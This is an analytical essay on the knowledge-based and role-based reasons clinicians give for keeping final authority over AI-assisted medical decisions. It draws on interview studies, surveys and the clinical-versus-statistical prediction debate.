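# Grounds on which clinicians demand control over AI-assisted medical decisions

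## The two kinds of reason clinicians give for keeping control

A clinical decision support system is software that takes in data about a particular patient and gives a clinician a prediction or a recommendation. Older systems apply rules that people wrote, such as a warning when two drugs interact. Machine learning systems extract patterns from large collections of past cases and compute what is statistically most likely for the patient. Clinicians nearly always want to keep the final say, meaning the authority to accept, change or reject a recommendation before it affects the patient. Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital for *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, and almost all of them wanted this authority.

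One kind of reason is that the doctor knows something the machine does not. The other is that the doctor's role makes the decision hers to make and answer for. People often give both kinds together, although evidence affects them very differently.

### Three forms of decision support

An image reader is software that marks possible abnormalities on a scan. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, mention such tools for CT images and examinations of the back of the eye, where the physician verifies what the software has marked. She can do this by looking at the same image.

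A risk score is harder to check. It takes a fixed list of inputs (age, diagnoses, blood results) and returns the probability of an outcome such as death or readmission. If the score puts a patient's risk of death at 8 percent and he dies, that alone does not show that the score was wrong. But the clinician can check whether the assumptions behind the number hold for this patient. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a legal study of why lawmakers put people into automated decisions, describes a hypothetical calculator of treatment risk that assumes blood transfusions are available. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood, or for a clinic that has none.

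Large language models can draft a whole treatment plan. They don't need a fixed list of inputs, so a clinician can type in whatever she knows. Some of what doctors know and the model lacks may therefore take only a sentence to add.

### What "control" can mean

A doctor who asks for control over such tools may be asking for any of six things.

1. Being informed. The clinician knows that a system is in use and has some idea of what lies behind its output. The Ghent physicians mostly wanted general information about a suggestion, and did not insist on a full account of how the software had reached it.
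2. Choosing whether to use the tool. In one of the studies covered by *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*, a scoping review from 2025, participants saw no threat to their autonomy as long as adoption was voluntary.
3. Approving each output. The World Medical Association's *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) defines "physician-in-the-loop" this way: a licensed physician reviews all AI outputs, and keeps final authority over them, before they shape care.
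4. Overriding. The clinician can act against a recommendation, whether or not she has to approve the ones she agrees with.
5. Setting limits in advance. Clinicians decide which tasks software may do unattended and which it may not. The American Medical Association, in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), wants physicians to help define where human oversight remains essential.
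6. Having a say in which tools the hospital buys. The World Medical Association wants physicians to take part in decisions about technology "from the outset".

Clinicians can have one of these powers without another. A hospital can buy a product that all its doctors advised against and still let them override every recommendation it makes. A radiologist who agrees that software may clear a certain class of normal X-rays sets a limit in advance but gives up approval of each output within it. The World Medical Association asks for review of every output but also accepts that AI may work independently on specific, well-defined tasks under human accountability. These two provisions are hard to reconcile unless a different kind of control applies to those tasks.

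Even the power to override can be stronger or weaker. The Ghent respondents wanted to be able to overrule the system at all times, but several preferred a design that required them to give a reason first. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues conclude that these physicians in fact wanted very limited control.

Academic writing is often no clearer about the purpose of control. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, reviewed 42 health-related documents that use the phrase "meaningful human control", a term from the debate over autonomous weapons. Of the 168 passages they analysed, 124 gave no purpose for the control. The most common purposes given were conformity with ethical or legal norms (23 passages) and the attribution of responsibility (22). Better decision-making was not among the top two, which is a little surprising in a field that usually defends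 oversight as a safety measure.

### Knowledge and role

A knowledge-based reason is a claim to control because the clinician knows or understands something relevant that the AI does not. The literature usually calls such reasons "epistemic". The knowledge may be of three sorts:

- Facts about the patient's condition. The doctor has pressed on the abdomen, or remembers a drug reaction that nobody wrote down.
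- Medical science. She knows that a blood marker of inflammation rises after surgery even without infection, and so distrusts a high infection score on the day after an operation.
- Patient context, meaning the circumstances, history, wishes and values that bear on the decision and may be missing from the recorded data. The Jehovah's Witness belongs here.

Clinicians give a role-based reason when they claim control because professional norms, autonomy or accountability assign the decision to them. In this debate, professional autonomy has a narrow meaning. Funer and Wiesing define it as the physician's freedom to judge what is medically indicated and propose it to the patient. They distinguish it from the profession's right to regulate itself and from the personal freedom of conscience that lets a doctor decline to perform an abortion. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and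 answer for its result. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 German interview study, general practice trainees gave an almost purely role-based reason. They regarded responsibility for diagnosis and treatment as inseparable from the physician's professional role, whether or not AI was involved.

The division resembles one that Crootof and colleagues draw for automated decisions in general, in a list of nine roles that a human in the loop may play. Corrective roles, in which the person catches errors, adapts a general rule to an unusual case or counteracts bias, assume that the person can see something the machine misses. Accountability roles, which fix who bears liability or blame, and justificatory roles, in which a person supplies the reasons for a decision, do not assume this. Dignitary roles fit the division awkwardly. If a machine's verdict on a serious matter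 offends a patient's dignity, the remedy is to involve a human being, but showing that this person must be a doctor takes a further argument.

Some motives for control fit neither kind. Crootof and colleagues include the "warm body" role, which exists to preserve jobs. Some of the Ghent physicians wanted control but gave no reason for it; one said, "I always want to do what I want." Such a motive explains why a physician demands control but gives a patient or a hospital little reason to grant it.

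### A discharge order

In a hypothetical case, a 79-year-old woman has spent four days in hospital with pneumonia. Her temperature, oxygen level and blood tests are back to normal, and a decision support system, using her record, recommends discharging her today with five more days of antibiotic tablets. That morning her doctor learned in conversation that she lives alone and cannot get the tablets, because the only pharmacy she can reach has none until Monday and nobody can drive her to another. Neither fact is in her record. The hospital's rules require the doctor's signature on the discharge order.

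The woman's living alone is a knowledge-based reason for keeping control, of the patient-context kind. It is consistent with the record, but it means nobody will notice if she gets worse at home. The missing tablets are a stronger reason of the same kind, because the recommendation assumes she will take them. As in the blood transfusion error, the calculation is sound but rests on an assumption that is false for the patient.

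Having to sign the discharge order gives the doctor a role-based reason for keeping control, which does not depend on whether discharge is a good idea. If a neighbour had fetched the tablets and a daughter had come to stay, the recommendation to discharge would have been right, but the doctor would still have had to sign the order and answer for it.

The two kinds of reason can also belong to different people. A nurse who heard the same conversation has both pieces of knowledge but no authority to sign, so she has a knowledge-based reason to stop the discharge but no role-based claim to decide it. A covering doctor who has never met the patient has a role-based claim because he must sign, but he has no knowledge-based reason because he knows nothing that the software lacks.

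The two kinds of reason also support different kinds of control. The doctor could put her knowledge to use by overriding the system, but she could also do so by entering "lives alone, no access to tablets" in a text box and running the system again. A text box is not enough if she must sign the order, because it makes little sense to hold her answerable for an order she had no power to refuse.

### The question that separates them

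The reasons fall into two kinds, depending on whether clinicians who give them would still demand control if the AI had all the information they have and studies had shown that it made better decisions.

When the doctor in the discharge case types in her two facts, the recommendation changes to keeping the patient until Monday, so she no longer has a knowledge-based reason to override it. One case is little evidence about the next, so the question also includes studies of the system's performance. A doctor who would then be content to let the system discharge patients on its own had a knowledge-based reason for keeping control. If she would still insist that the decision is hers, her reason is at least partly role-based.

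The measure of which decisions are "decided better" has to include what the patient wants. If the studies counted only deaths and readmissions, the doctor could object that this woman would rather take her chances at home than spend another weekend on a ward. That objection would rest on knowledge of her wishes, not on the doctor's professional role. The studies should also compare AI acting alone with a clinician who sees the AI's output and has the final say, rather than with a clinician working unaided. Which of these does better is still disputed. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that an August essay in the medical journal *JAMA* argued that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes.

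The question is an analytical device, so using it doesn't require believing that such a system exists. Someone may think it never could, because some of what clinicians know is tacit and can't be typed into a text box. That position is still knowledge-based, because it is a prediction that the condition will never be met and leaves open what would follow if it were.

Clinicians seldom fit neatly into one group. Some of the Ghent physicians rejected full automation even supposing that the AI could do every part of the job. But the respondent whom Van Cauwenberge and colleagues label R16 gave a knowledge-based reason, that patient files never contain all the necessary data, and granted that a system with all the information would often be more reliable than a human. R16 also wished always to do "what I want". The separating question would remove the objection about files but not that wish.

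Official statements also mix the two kinds of reason. The World Medical Association calls physician judgement "both an ethical imperative and a practical necessity". The American Medical Association expects patients to keep relying on physicians for "synthesis, discernment, and accountability". The first two are abilities that a machine might come to match, and the third is a duty. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a 2025 systematic review, includes the argument that physicians are ultimately responsible because an algorithm will never have the epistemic authority to be their equal "sparring partner". That argument draws a conclusion about the physician's role from a claim about knowledge.

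Some of this mixing has a respectable explanation. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, a 2025 paper on medical AI, sets out the common philosophical view that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she could reasonably have known what she was doing and had the power to affect it. A doctor who must answer for discharging a patient therefore has a role-based reason to want information as well as a veto. When she asks for an explanation of the system's output, she may sound as if she is claiming to know better, but she needs the explanation to be able to answer for the result.

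### What evidence can do to each reason

Evidence can directly support or defeat a knowledge-based reason. If doctors claim the final say because they catch what the software misses, researchers can compare outcomes with and without their intervention. If the intervention doesn't improve outcomes, the claim loses its basis, at least for that tool, that task and patients like those in the study.

A study showing that software makes better discharge decisions cannot by itself defeat a role-based reason, because it does not show who ought to answer for those decisions. That requires a further premise connecting performance with authority, which Funer and Wiesing supply. They argue that physicians have professional autonomy only because it serves the patient's well-being and will, so limiting it is legitimate if some other means serves those ends better. Given that premise, evidence about outcomes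 is relevant to the doctor's role. They add that a physician may still decline a recommendation if she has arguments that it is not the best for the individual case. The doctor with the 79-year-old patient has such arguments, but her colleague who has never met the woman can cite only his signature, which on this account does not justify refusing a sound recommendation.

One can reject the premise, and the clearest example comes from criminal law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend trial by jury because jurors could themselves one day be defendants, and they would admit robot jurors only once there are robot defendants. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), they say this is a reason to keep some judgements human even if machines become superior in every utilitarian sense. A reason of that form would pass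 the separating question, but it is less certain that medicine has one. Doctors do become patients, but a jury's authority comes from its members being the defendant's equals, while a doctor's has traditionally come from knowing more than the patient does.

Appeals to liability also need a further premise. In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a small 2026 interview study, some participants reasoned that physicians should remain responsible because they are legally accountable. Under current law, this may be a sound reason for a doctor to insist on reading what she signs. But a legislature could make the hospital or the manufacturer liable instead, and anyone relying on this argument would then have to explain why liability should stay with physicians.

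## What clinicians say in interviews and surveys

In August 2026 Sermo, which runs an online network for doctors, reported that 99 percent of the physicians it surveyed agreed that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted clinical recommendations. Seventy-six percent said AI should support physicians in clinical decisions, not replace them. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* (2026), no respondent wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without physician oversight.

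A doctor might agree with the 99 percent because she expects to catch the software's errors, because a patient could sue her over them, or because she dislikes taking orders from a computer. The statement also doesn't specify whether "final authority" means approving every output or having the right to override outputs, even if she seldom does.

The American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* (2026) covers a different power, the say over which tools a practice adopts. Eighty-five percent of physicians wanted to be consulted about adoption or to be responsible for it. The association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*, and participation was voluntary. This figure also measures a demand, and researchers have had to interview clinicians to learn the reasons for it.

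### Three motives at Ghent

Van Cauwenberge and colleagues ran their study when Ghent University Hospital was about to replace its electronic record system, which had no decision support, with one that did. They asked 24 physicians to think aloud while classifying 30 statements about what a hypothetical system might do in four clinical situations. Two situations involved drug orders, with warnings about problems such as interactions. The third involved ordering and interpreting scans for a diagnostic problem, and the fourth was a complex case in which the system gave more advanced help. The statements varied in how much the system explained, how certain its advice was, and whether it interrupted or blocked the physician. This sorting technique, called a Q-sort, is used to find patterns in people's attitudes, but the findings about motives come from the recorded talk rather than the sorting.

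Many participants wanted final responsibility to stay with the physician. The researchers grouped their explanations under three headings: psychological, epistemological and autonomy.

Van Cauwenberge and colleagues use the label "psychological" for respondents who simply wanted to stay in control and gave no objective reason, such as R16, the physician who always wants to do "what I want". This is a wish rather than a justification, because a justification must give other people a reason they can examine and accept or dispute. No study of patient outcomes could count for or against R16's wish, though the wish may still deserve some weight as an interest. The researchers compare the situation to a labour dispute and point out that many physicians regard medicine as a vocation, so automation threatens their identity as well as their income.

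The label may be slightly unfair to R16, though. R16 also said "I have my reasons to do what I do", without saying what they were. If the interviewer had asked for those reasons, R16 might have belonged under another heading.

The epistemological motive is that the physician should always know what is going on. R15 said that physicians will be more willing to follow a suggestion the more information the system gives them. This position is milder than R16's, since a good enough explanation would lead the physician to defer. It also differs from the knowledge-based reasons defined earlier, because R15 says that a doctor needs grounds for accepting a recommendation but doesn't claim to know anything the system lacks.

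Physicians gave the more familiar knowledge-based reasons elsewhere in the interviews, when they discussed their skills and the weaknesses of AI. They said that patient files are incomplete, that no two consultations are alike, and that software, unlike a colleague, cannot defend a suggestion when challenged. R20 gave the less obvious reason that the system lacks information about the particular doctor. It may recommend the treatment with the best published results when the patient would do better with the technique that doctor knows best. Counting only the three headings would therefore underestimate how often the Ghent physicians appealed to knowledge.

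Respondents under the autonomy heading felt that a system that made the decision would disregard their standing as professionals. This reason appeals to the physician's role, but they gave little support for it. R11 said "The final choice should always stay with the physician" without explaining why the role should include that choice. This is partly because respondents almost never made explicit ethical arguments. They assumed that a task belonged to the physician or to the AI, judged each proposal by whether it respected that division, and saw no need to argue for the role itself.

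Van Cauwenberge and colleagues stress that the three categories overlap. Their example is R1, who did not want the system "to order me around". This expresses a dislike, which suggests the psychological category, but being ordered around is also a threat to autonomy. They suggest that some respondents may not separate these motives. They also conclude that participants cared more about feeling in charge than about how much control they actually had, which is easier to understand if much of the talk of autonomy stems from a wish for control.

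### Relying on the system or checking it

German medical students disagreed about what a doctor should do with a recommendation once the system has proved useful. For *Clinicians' roles and necessary levels of understanding in the use of artificial intelligence*, Funer et al. (2024) interviewed 15 of them, in their fourth or fifth year, by video call in the summer of 2021. The students considered a tool that guided a surgeon inside the abdomen and suggested where to cut, and an app that predicted the course of chronic kidney disease and helped to plan treatment.

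All participants first wanted evidence that doctors make better decisions with the tool than without it. The researchers reconstructed two models of the clinician's role from participants' views on what should happen next.

"The one relying" thinks the evidence is enough to justify using the tool. In this view, mistakes are part of medicine, so a doctor should use whatever causes the least harm on average. Using the tool is still the right decision even if it errs in a particular case, and the doctor is not accountable for the harm as long as she told the patient about the risk beforehand. She needs to know that a competent body has examined the tool, but not how it works. One student of this type admitted to having little interest in the question.

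"The one controlling" accepts the same evidence but sees it as her job to judge whether each recommendation fits the patient. She considers herself at fault if she adopts a wrong one without checking, which one student called malpractice. She therefore wants to understand the basics of machine learning, which data the system learned from, and how it reached its result. Some students of this type also thought a doctor should have enough clinical experience to manage the case without the tool.

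Two of the students clearly matched the relying model and six the controlling one, while others combined elements of both. The controlling students said both that a clinician can take in circumstances nobody can type into the input fields and that the responsibility remained theirs whatever the system recommended. For the relying students, professional duty meant choosing the method with the best record. Someone can therefore take the physician's role seriously without asking to check each output.

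Funer et al. treat this as an old conflict in medicine between doing what is best for patients as a group and doing what is best for the individual patient. They acknowledge that case-by-case checking might produce more errors overall. But the evidence the students asked for, a comparison of doctors with the tool and doctors without it, may not support relying on the tool without checking. If the doctors in such a trial checked the recommendations, a doctor who stops checking can't assume that her patients will get the same benefit. She would need evidence about the tool working alone.

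### Knowing the patient

Clinicians who look after people with several chronic illnesses gave patient context as their main reason for wanting control over AI-assisted decisions. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 clinicians in the West Midlands of England. Thirteen were general practitioners or trainees, and the others were nurse practitioners, pharmacists and geriatricians. The GPs discussed a fictional patient who needed an antidepressant that wouldn't interact badly with her other drugs or worsen her existing conditions. They described how they would normally choose one, then imagined using a tool that presents the best options based on health records.

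Sixteen of the 20 said that an experienced clinician and an informed patient must oversee any decision the tool advises. They doubted that AI could take everything into account, including social and cultural factors. Half also described picking up cues as a craft. One GP said she can tell from a patient's first words on the telephone that the depression has lifted. Only three worried about the legal consequences of not following the AI. So the reasons were mostly about knowledge, although one GP said she never wanted to become "a servant of an AI", which is closer to what R1 said in Ghent.

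All 20 participants also expected AI to cope with many factors at once, such as diagnoses, drugs and test results. One GP thought AI becomes more important as decisions become more complex, and said he wouldn't double-check its output because doing so would "do away with the value of it". The group thought AI would miss mainly the social and emotional side of a case.

Three of the 20 were nurse practitioners, who discussed a decision about diabetes or blood pressure drugs instead of Janet's antidepressant. One of them thought the tool would simply replace human intelligence with artificial intelligence on the team that discusses a patient. Everyone in the study prescribed or reviewed medicines, so these nurses were in a position closer to a GP's than to that of the ward nurse in the discharge example, who knew about the missing tablets but could not sign. Three people are too few to show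 whether nurses' reasons differ from doctors'. Funer et al. also interviewed nursing trainees in the same project, but published those results separately.

Hospital physicians in the Netherlands gave both knowledge-based and role-based reasons. For *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians*, Lamberts, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of them about what it means to do the job well and how AI might change that. The physicians insisted that final responsibility stay with them, both to protect their professional autonomy and to make sure that the patient's values and circumstances continue to guide decisions. They accepted AI for decisions that follow a protocol, but they thought a human has to notice when the protocol doesn't fit. One radiologist gave a knowledge-based reason, saying that an algorithm "has no idea" when it should deviate. A surgeon gave a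 role-based reason, describing the craft as being willing to decide, take responsibility and "sometimes dare to choose".

These physicians mostly saw AI as reducing their autonomy. Several feared that its recommendations would gradually become the norm, making it harder for doctors to justify departing from them. Autonomy came up partly because the researchers had started from a framework that listed it as an element of craftsmanship. But the physicians also added collaboration to the framework's elements, and they said little about one it already included, a sense of calling.

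Doctors may be far from having the knowledge they appeal to when they demand control over AI-assisted decisions. For *Doctors' perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems*, Huang, Lim and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 hospital doctors in Singapore about a story in which a surgeon treats a tourist from South India who has developed an infection after an operation. The surgeon has a system that learned to recommend antibiotics from the hospital's own past patients. The bacteria common in South India may differ, so the recommendation could be wrong for her, which gives a doctor who knows this a strong reason to override it. Yet 14 of the 30 saw the problem only after the interviewer prompted them to think about where the data came from, and six never addressed it.

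Later in the interview, the system recommended a narrow-spectrum antibiotic, which acts on fewer kinds of bacteria and does less to encourage resistance. Half the doctors would have prescribed a broad-spectrum drug instead, because they did not trust a system trained only on local patients. Many of them had got that reason from the interviewer. Others wanted to be cautious because they treat patients with weak immune systems. Ten would have followed the recommendation.

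Huang and colleagues also asked what Max should do if the patient refused the recommended drug because she feared side effects. Two-thirds of the doctors would have tried to persuade her to take it, and ten suggested looking for an alternative. Persuasion can be respectful, and one doctor wanted to find out first why she was afraid. But if clinicians claim control because they know what the patient wants, it matters how readily they would act on her wishes.

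### Answering for the result

Most of the same Singapore doctors did not think the system would reduce their freedom to decide, and their reason was based on their role: they would remain liable for malpractice. Twenty-two of the 30 said the doctor is liable if a patient gets worse after the doctor follows a wrong recommendation. One said, "You can't blame a machine." Another thought the hospital was responsible because it had told its doctors to use the tool.

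The inference from liability to autonomy is weaker than these doctors supposed. A doctor can be fully liable for a decision and still feel unable to go against the software. Liability can also distort the decision. Huang and colleagues suspect that doctors hesitate to accept unusual recommendations because only standard treatment protects them in court. If so, a doctor may override the system to protect herself, and her liability would not show that the override helps the patient.

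*Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* reports interviews with seven German hospital physicians who had used KINBIOTICS, an AI system that helps doctors choose antibiotics for sepsis. Grosser and colleagues held the interviews mainly to test their questions, which they had based on a seven-component model of physician autonomy. All seven physicians rejected AI as the decision-maker, and most expected no loss of clinical autonomy. Besides legal accountability, some gave a knowledge-based reason: AI cannot replace clinical experience. One mentioned end-of-life decisions, where a person can see what the patient and family need at that moment.

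Some of the seven participants worried that employers and insurers would pressure them to follow AI recommendations for cheaper care. A formal right to override the AI would not protect a doctor from that pressure. Participants also disagreed about how they would react to a recommendation that conflicted with their own judgment. One said it would cause uncertainty, and another said it would not, because no AI system could match a doctor's experience and values.

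Grosser and colleagues reviewed the interview literature in *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*. They searched for work published before November 2023 and found seven qualitative studies, only one of which explicitly focused on physician autonomy. Participants in five studies feared that AI would reduce their autonomy in clinical decisions. Participants in four thought AI could strengthen it, for instance by confirming a less experienced doctor's judgement. Participants in three agreed that physicians should remain the final authority.

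One of the seven, a study of stroke care titled *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence* (Amann, Vayena and colleagues, 2023), interviewed 14 health professionals, half of them physicians, and also stroke survivors and relatives. Many participants said that clinicians should interpret the system's output and not trust it blindly. This reason is implicitly knowledge-based, since interpretation is useful only if the clinician can add something. Participants also warned that clinicians would be less likely to challenge a system they had come to regard as an adviser.

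### How much weight the answers can bear

The reasons physicians give may not be the ones that move them, and the Ghent interviews offer slight evidence of this. Respondents were much more likely to think a field too special to automate if it was their own. R19, a surgeon, expected software to take over diagnosis and the choice of therapy but called the automation of surgery "impossible". R17 was more lenient about AI in jobs she did not do herself. If these physicians' real concern were gaps in the data or the uniqueness of each case, they should have had the same doubts about their colleagues' work. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues interpret this pattern as a fear of replacement, like that of factory workers facing robots.

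A kinder possible reading is that people know the difficulties of their own work but underestimate those of other people's, so R19 may have been right about surgery and wrong about diagnosis. Interviews alone can't show which reading is correct. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues set out to find hidden drivers beneath the usual complaints about such software, which may have inclined them toward the less flattering reading.

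The samples are small, and the counts are weaker evidence than they seem. The 16 of 20 that Cooper and colleagues report are people who raised or discussed a theme in a loosely structured conversation, and the other four did not necessarily disagree. All 20 were volunteers who had answered advertisements. Even if they had been a random sample answering a fixed question, the true share among such clinicians could lie anywhere between about 56 and 94 percent.

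Most respondents were also talking about tools they had hardly used.

| Study | Respondents | Experience of AI decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Amann and colleagues | 14 stroke-care professionals, Germany and Switzerland | None mentioned any direct experience |
| Funer et al. | 15 medical students, Germany | Responded to two hypothetical tools |
| Van Cauwenberge and colleagues | 24 hospital physicians, Belgium | Little exposure to decision support in patient records |
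| Huang and colleagues | 30 hospital doctors, Singapore | 20 had no prior understanding of AI systems; almost all had used a rule-based one |
| Cooper and colleagues | 20 clinicians, mostly GPs, England | 18 had little or no experience of AI in health care |
| Lamberts and colleagues | 20 hospital physicians, Netherlands | Limited active use in routine care |
| *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* | 7 hospital physicians, Germany | All had used one antibiotic system |

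The seven KINBIOTICS users are the exception, and using the system had not led any of them to give up the demand for the final say. But they came from only two hospitals and kept switching between talking about the system they knew and systems they imagined. Several of the other studies asked about tools with fixed inputs, before chatbots were common in medicine. A doctor who complains that such a tool has no information about the patient's home life might answer differently about a model that she can give this information to.

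Interviewers have seldom asked whether clinicians would still want control over an AI that had all their information and made better decisions. The German students came fairly close when they discussed what a doctor should do once a tool has proved its benefit. Those who favored control still wanted to check every recommendation. But they also believed that the tool would miss part of the patient's context, so their answer doesn't show whether they would want the same control over a tool that missed nothing and decided better than they did.

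R22, one of the Ghent physicians who rejected full automation, said it would be "very dangerous" for AI both to diagnose and to prescribe, because this would bypass the physician's knowledge, and added that physicians "could just go home". Van Cauwenberge and colleagues conclude that R22 objected to replacing physicians in itself, rather than to any bad result. They may be right, but a doctor who worries about bypassing physicians' knowledge could equally be worried about patients.

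A survey could test how much of the demand for control rests on physicians' belief that their knowledge improves decisions. It would randomly assign physicians to read about one of two systems. The first would be an ordinary decision support system. The second would have the full record and anything the physician wanted to add, and would have done better in trials on its own than with a doctor reviewing it. If far fewer physicians wanted the final say over the second system, that would suggest that much of the demand rests on this belief. Some would no doubt still insist on the final say because they didn't believe the description, so the survey would also have to ask whether they believed it.

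## Knowledge of the patient and of medical science as a reason for control

Physicians who think that their knowledge improves AI-assisted decisions are relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The clinician has relevant evidence that the system lacks.
2. She can tell when that evidence matters to the decision.
3. She will use it well, so that her changes do patients more good than harm.

Therefore, the argument concludes, she should be able to override the system's recommendation.

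The argument fails if any of its premises is false. Suppose a decision support system recommends a blood thinner for an 80-year-old man whose irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke. A doctor who has only the patient's record, and knows no science that the software lacks, has nothing to add. A second doctor knows that the patient fell twice this winter, which the record omits. Falls make bleeding more likely, but the drug may still prevent more harm from strokes than it causes by bleeding, and knowing about the falls doesn't help her if she can't weigh these risks. A third doctor has a new blood test showing that the patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly. She is right that this matters, but she stops the drug instead of lowering the dose, as she should have, and he has a stroke.

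In interviews, clinicians mostly argue that they have evidence the system lacks. They say much less about recognising when that evidence matters, which they don't always do. Nearly half of the Singapore doctors whom Huang and colleagues interviewed didn't see why the patient's South Indian origin mattered until they were prompted.

### Wrong and missing facts

The simplest argument for clinician control is that the patient's record may be wrong or out of date. Someone may have entered a weight in pounds where the software expects kilograms, or a blood count may date from before a transfusion. The software then calculates from data that don't describe the patient. A doctor who notices this can justify having control without claiming to reason better than the software.

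But an error in the patient's weight is a poor reason for a general power to override, because a nurse or the patient could correct it and run the calculation again. Overriding becomes necessary when the software has no field for the relevant fact, or when nobody has time to enter it.

Missing data is trickier, because a record can reflect things that nobody wrote down. Doctors order tests when they suspect something, so the order alone can be a sign of their suspicion in the data used to train a model. In one model that predicted hospital readmission, a negative cocaine test was associated with a higher risk. A plausible explanation is that doctors ordered the test for patients whose circumstances already worried them, since the negative result itself could hardly raise the risk. If a clinician then raises the model's estimate because of the same circumstances, she may be counting one fact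 twice.

Popowicz (2021), in *Doctor Knows Best*, a philosophical account of medical authority, mentions a similar worry about patients who add their own reasons to an expert's opinion, since the expert has presumably considered those reasons already. He replies that an authority often lacks some of the evidence, and that in medicine the patient holds a good deal of it, such as what the symptoms feel like. A doctor who disagrees with software can give the same reply. But she still needs some idea of whether the software has already taken into account a fact she knows, and that may be hard to find out if nobody can follow how the system works.

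### The broken leg

Patient context raises the question of whether group statistics apply to individuals, which psychologists argued about long before medical AI. Gordon Allport objected that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80 percent chance of reoffending. The Ghent physicians who said that no two consultations are alike made much the same objection.

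Paul Meehl, who defended statistical prediction in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, rejected the general objection but accepted that a single fact can invalidate a good forecast. In his example, a formula gives a 90 percent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. If we then learn that he has just broken his leg, it would be unreasonable to stick with the formula, which leaves out broken legs because hardly anyone in the data had one.

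The broken-leg example works because the fact is certain, nearly decides the outcome, and is too rare for the formula to have captured it. Few of the facts that doctors cite have all three features. In the discharge case, the missing tablets have them, or come close, but the patient's living alone does not. Many elderly patients live alone, and most of them recover at home, so the question is how much living alone raises her risk. If hospitals recorded who lives alone, a statistical model could probably estimate that better than a doctor could.

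In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to make exceptions to a statistical conclusion make too many of them.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen even to a perceptive doctor. Suppose a system advises on 1,000 patients and is right about 980 of them. In each of the other 20 cases, a rare fact makes its recommendation wrong. The doctor catches 18 of these errors, but she also mistakenly sees an exception in 5 percent of the 980 ordinary cases and overrides 49 correct recommendations. Including the 2 errors she missed, she makes 51 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if she had always followed the system. To do better than the system, she would have to keep her mistaken overrides below about 2 percent of the ordinary cases.

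Mistakes often differ in how much harm they do, but this argument treats them as equally bad. If missing a true exception does five times as much harm as a needless override, the doctor's decisions lead to 59 units of harm, compared with 100 for the system alone. Sending a woman home without antibiotics could kill her, whereas keeping her in hospital until Monday takes up a bed and her weekend. So a doctor can be right to override even when she is probably mistaken, if the override does little harm and the danger it guards against is serious. This defence doesn't cover overrides that are themselves dangerous, such as withholding the blood thinner.

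When a clinician insists that a particular patient is different, Meehl's answer is to count how often she is right about this. Her claim is itself a prediction, so it can be checked against outcomes. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods. Researchers can measure what clinicians add, and London's claim is a reason to do so rather than take clinicians' word for it.

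### Causes and correlations

Medical science gives the clinician a less obvious claim to control, because most of it is available to anyone in textbooks. It supports her control over decisions only if it includes something that software can't supply. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) argue in *Epistemic authority and medical AI* that it does, because medicine looks for causes while machine learning finds correlations.

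They build on Popowicz, who starts from a puzzle about evidence-based medicine, the movement that asks doctors to base decisions on the best available research. It ranks systematic reviews of trials highest, followed by single randomised trials, then observational studies, and finally expert judgement and reasoning from biological mechanisms. If a doctor's opinion is such poor evidence, it is unclear why a patient should defer to it.

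Popowicz argues that the authority belongs to the practice of medicine, provided that the practice is a good way of getting to the truth. Doctors have authority because they know how to take part in that practice, and they "speak for the method itself". Their authority with patients mainly covers what counts as good evidence and how much weight it deserves. When Popowicz had a spreading rash and suspected his new mattress, his dermatologist said, "Forget about the mattress." Popowicz dropped the idea because the dermatologist knew better than he did which clues were worth following.

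Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that an AI model lacks the authority of medical science, however accurate it is, because it is built by a different method. In their account, medical scientists form hypotheses, test them and try to learn why things happen. Machine learning finds patterns in large amounts of data and needs no prior theory of the disease. The resulting model has only its data for checking whether its outputs are true. They conclude that doctors should treat the model as a useful tool and should not defer to it.

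The philosopher Alex John London had already questioned this picture of medicine, arguing that a doctor's recommendation can be as opaque and as lacking in theory as a machine's, and that producing good results matters more than explaining them. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades to stabilise mood, though nobody is sure why it works, and they gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Causal theories have also badly misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, and it took a series of trials to show that the theory was false.

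Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medical researchers try to fill gaps in their knowledge by running trials to establish causes, because doctors and patients want to know why something is so, not just that it is. They say that accepting an output just because it works may be practical, but it isn't a reason to think that one knows anything. They concede that the medical profession could decide to put practical success first, and they leave open whether it should.

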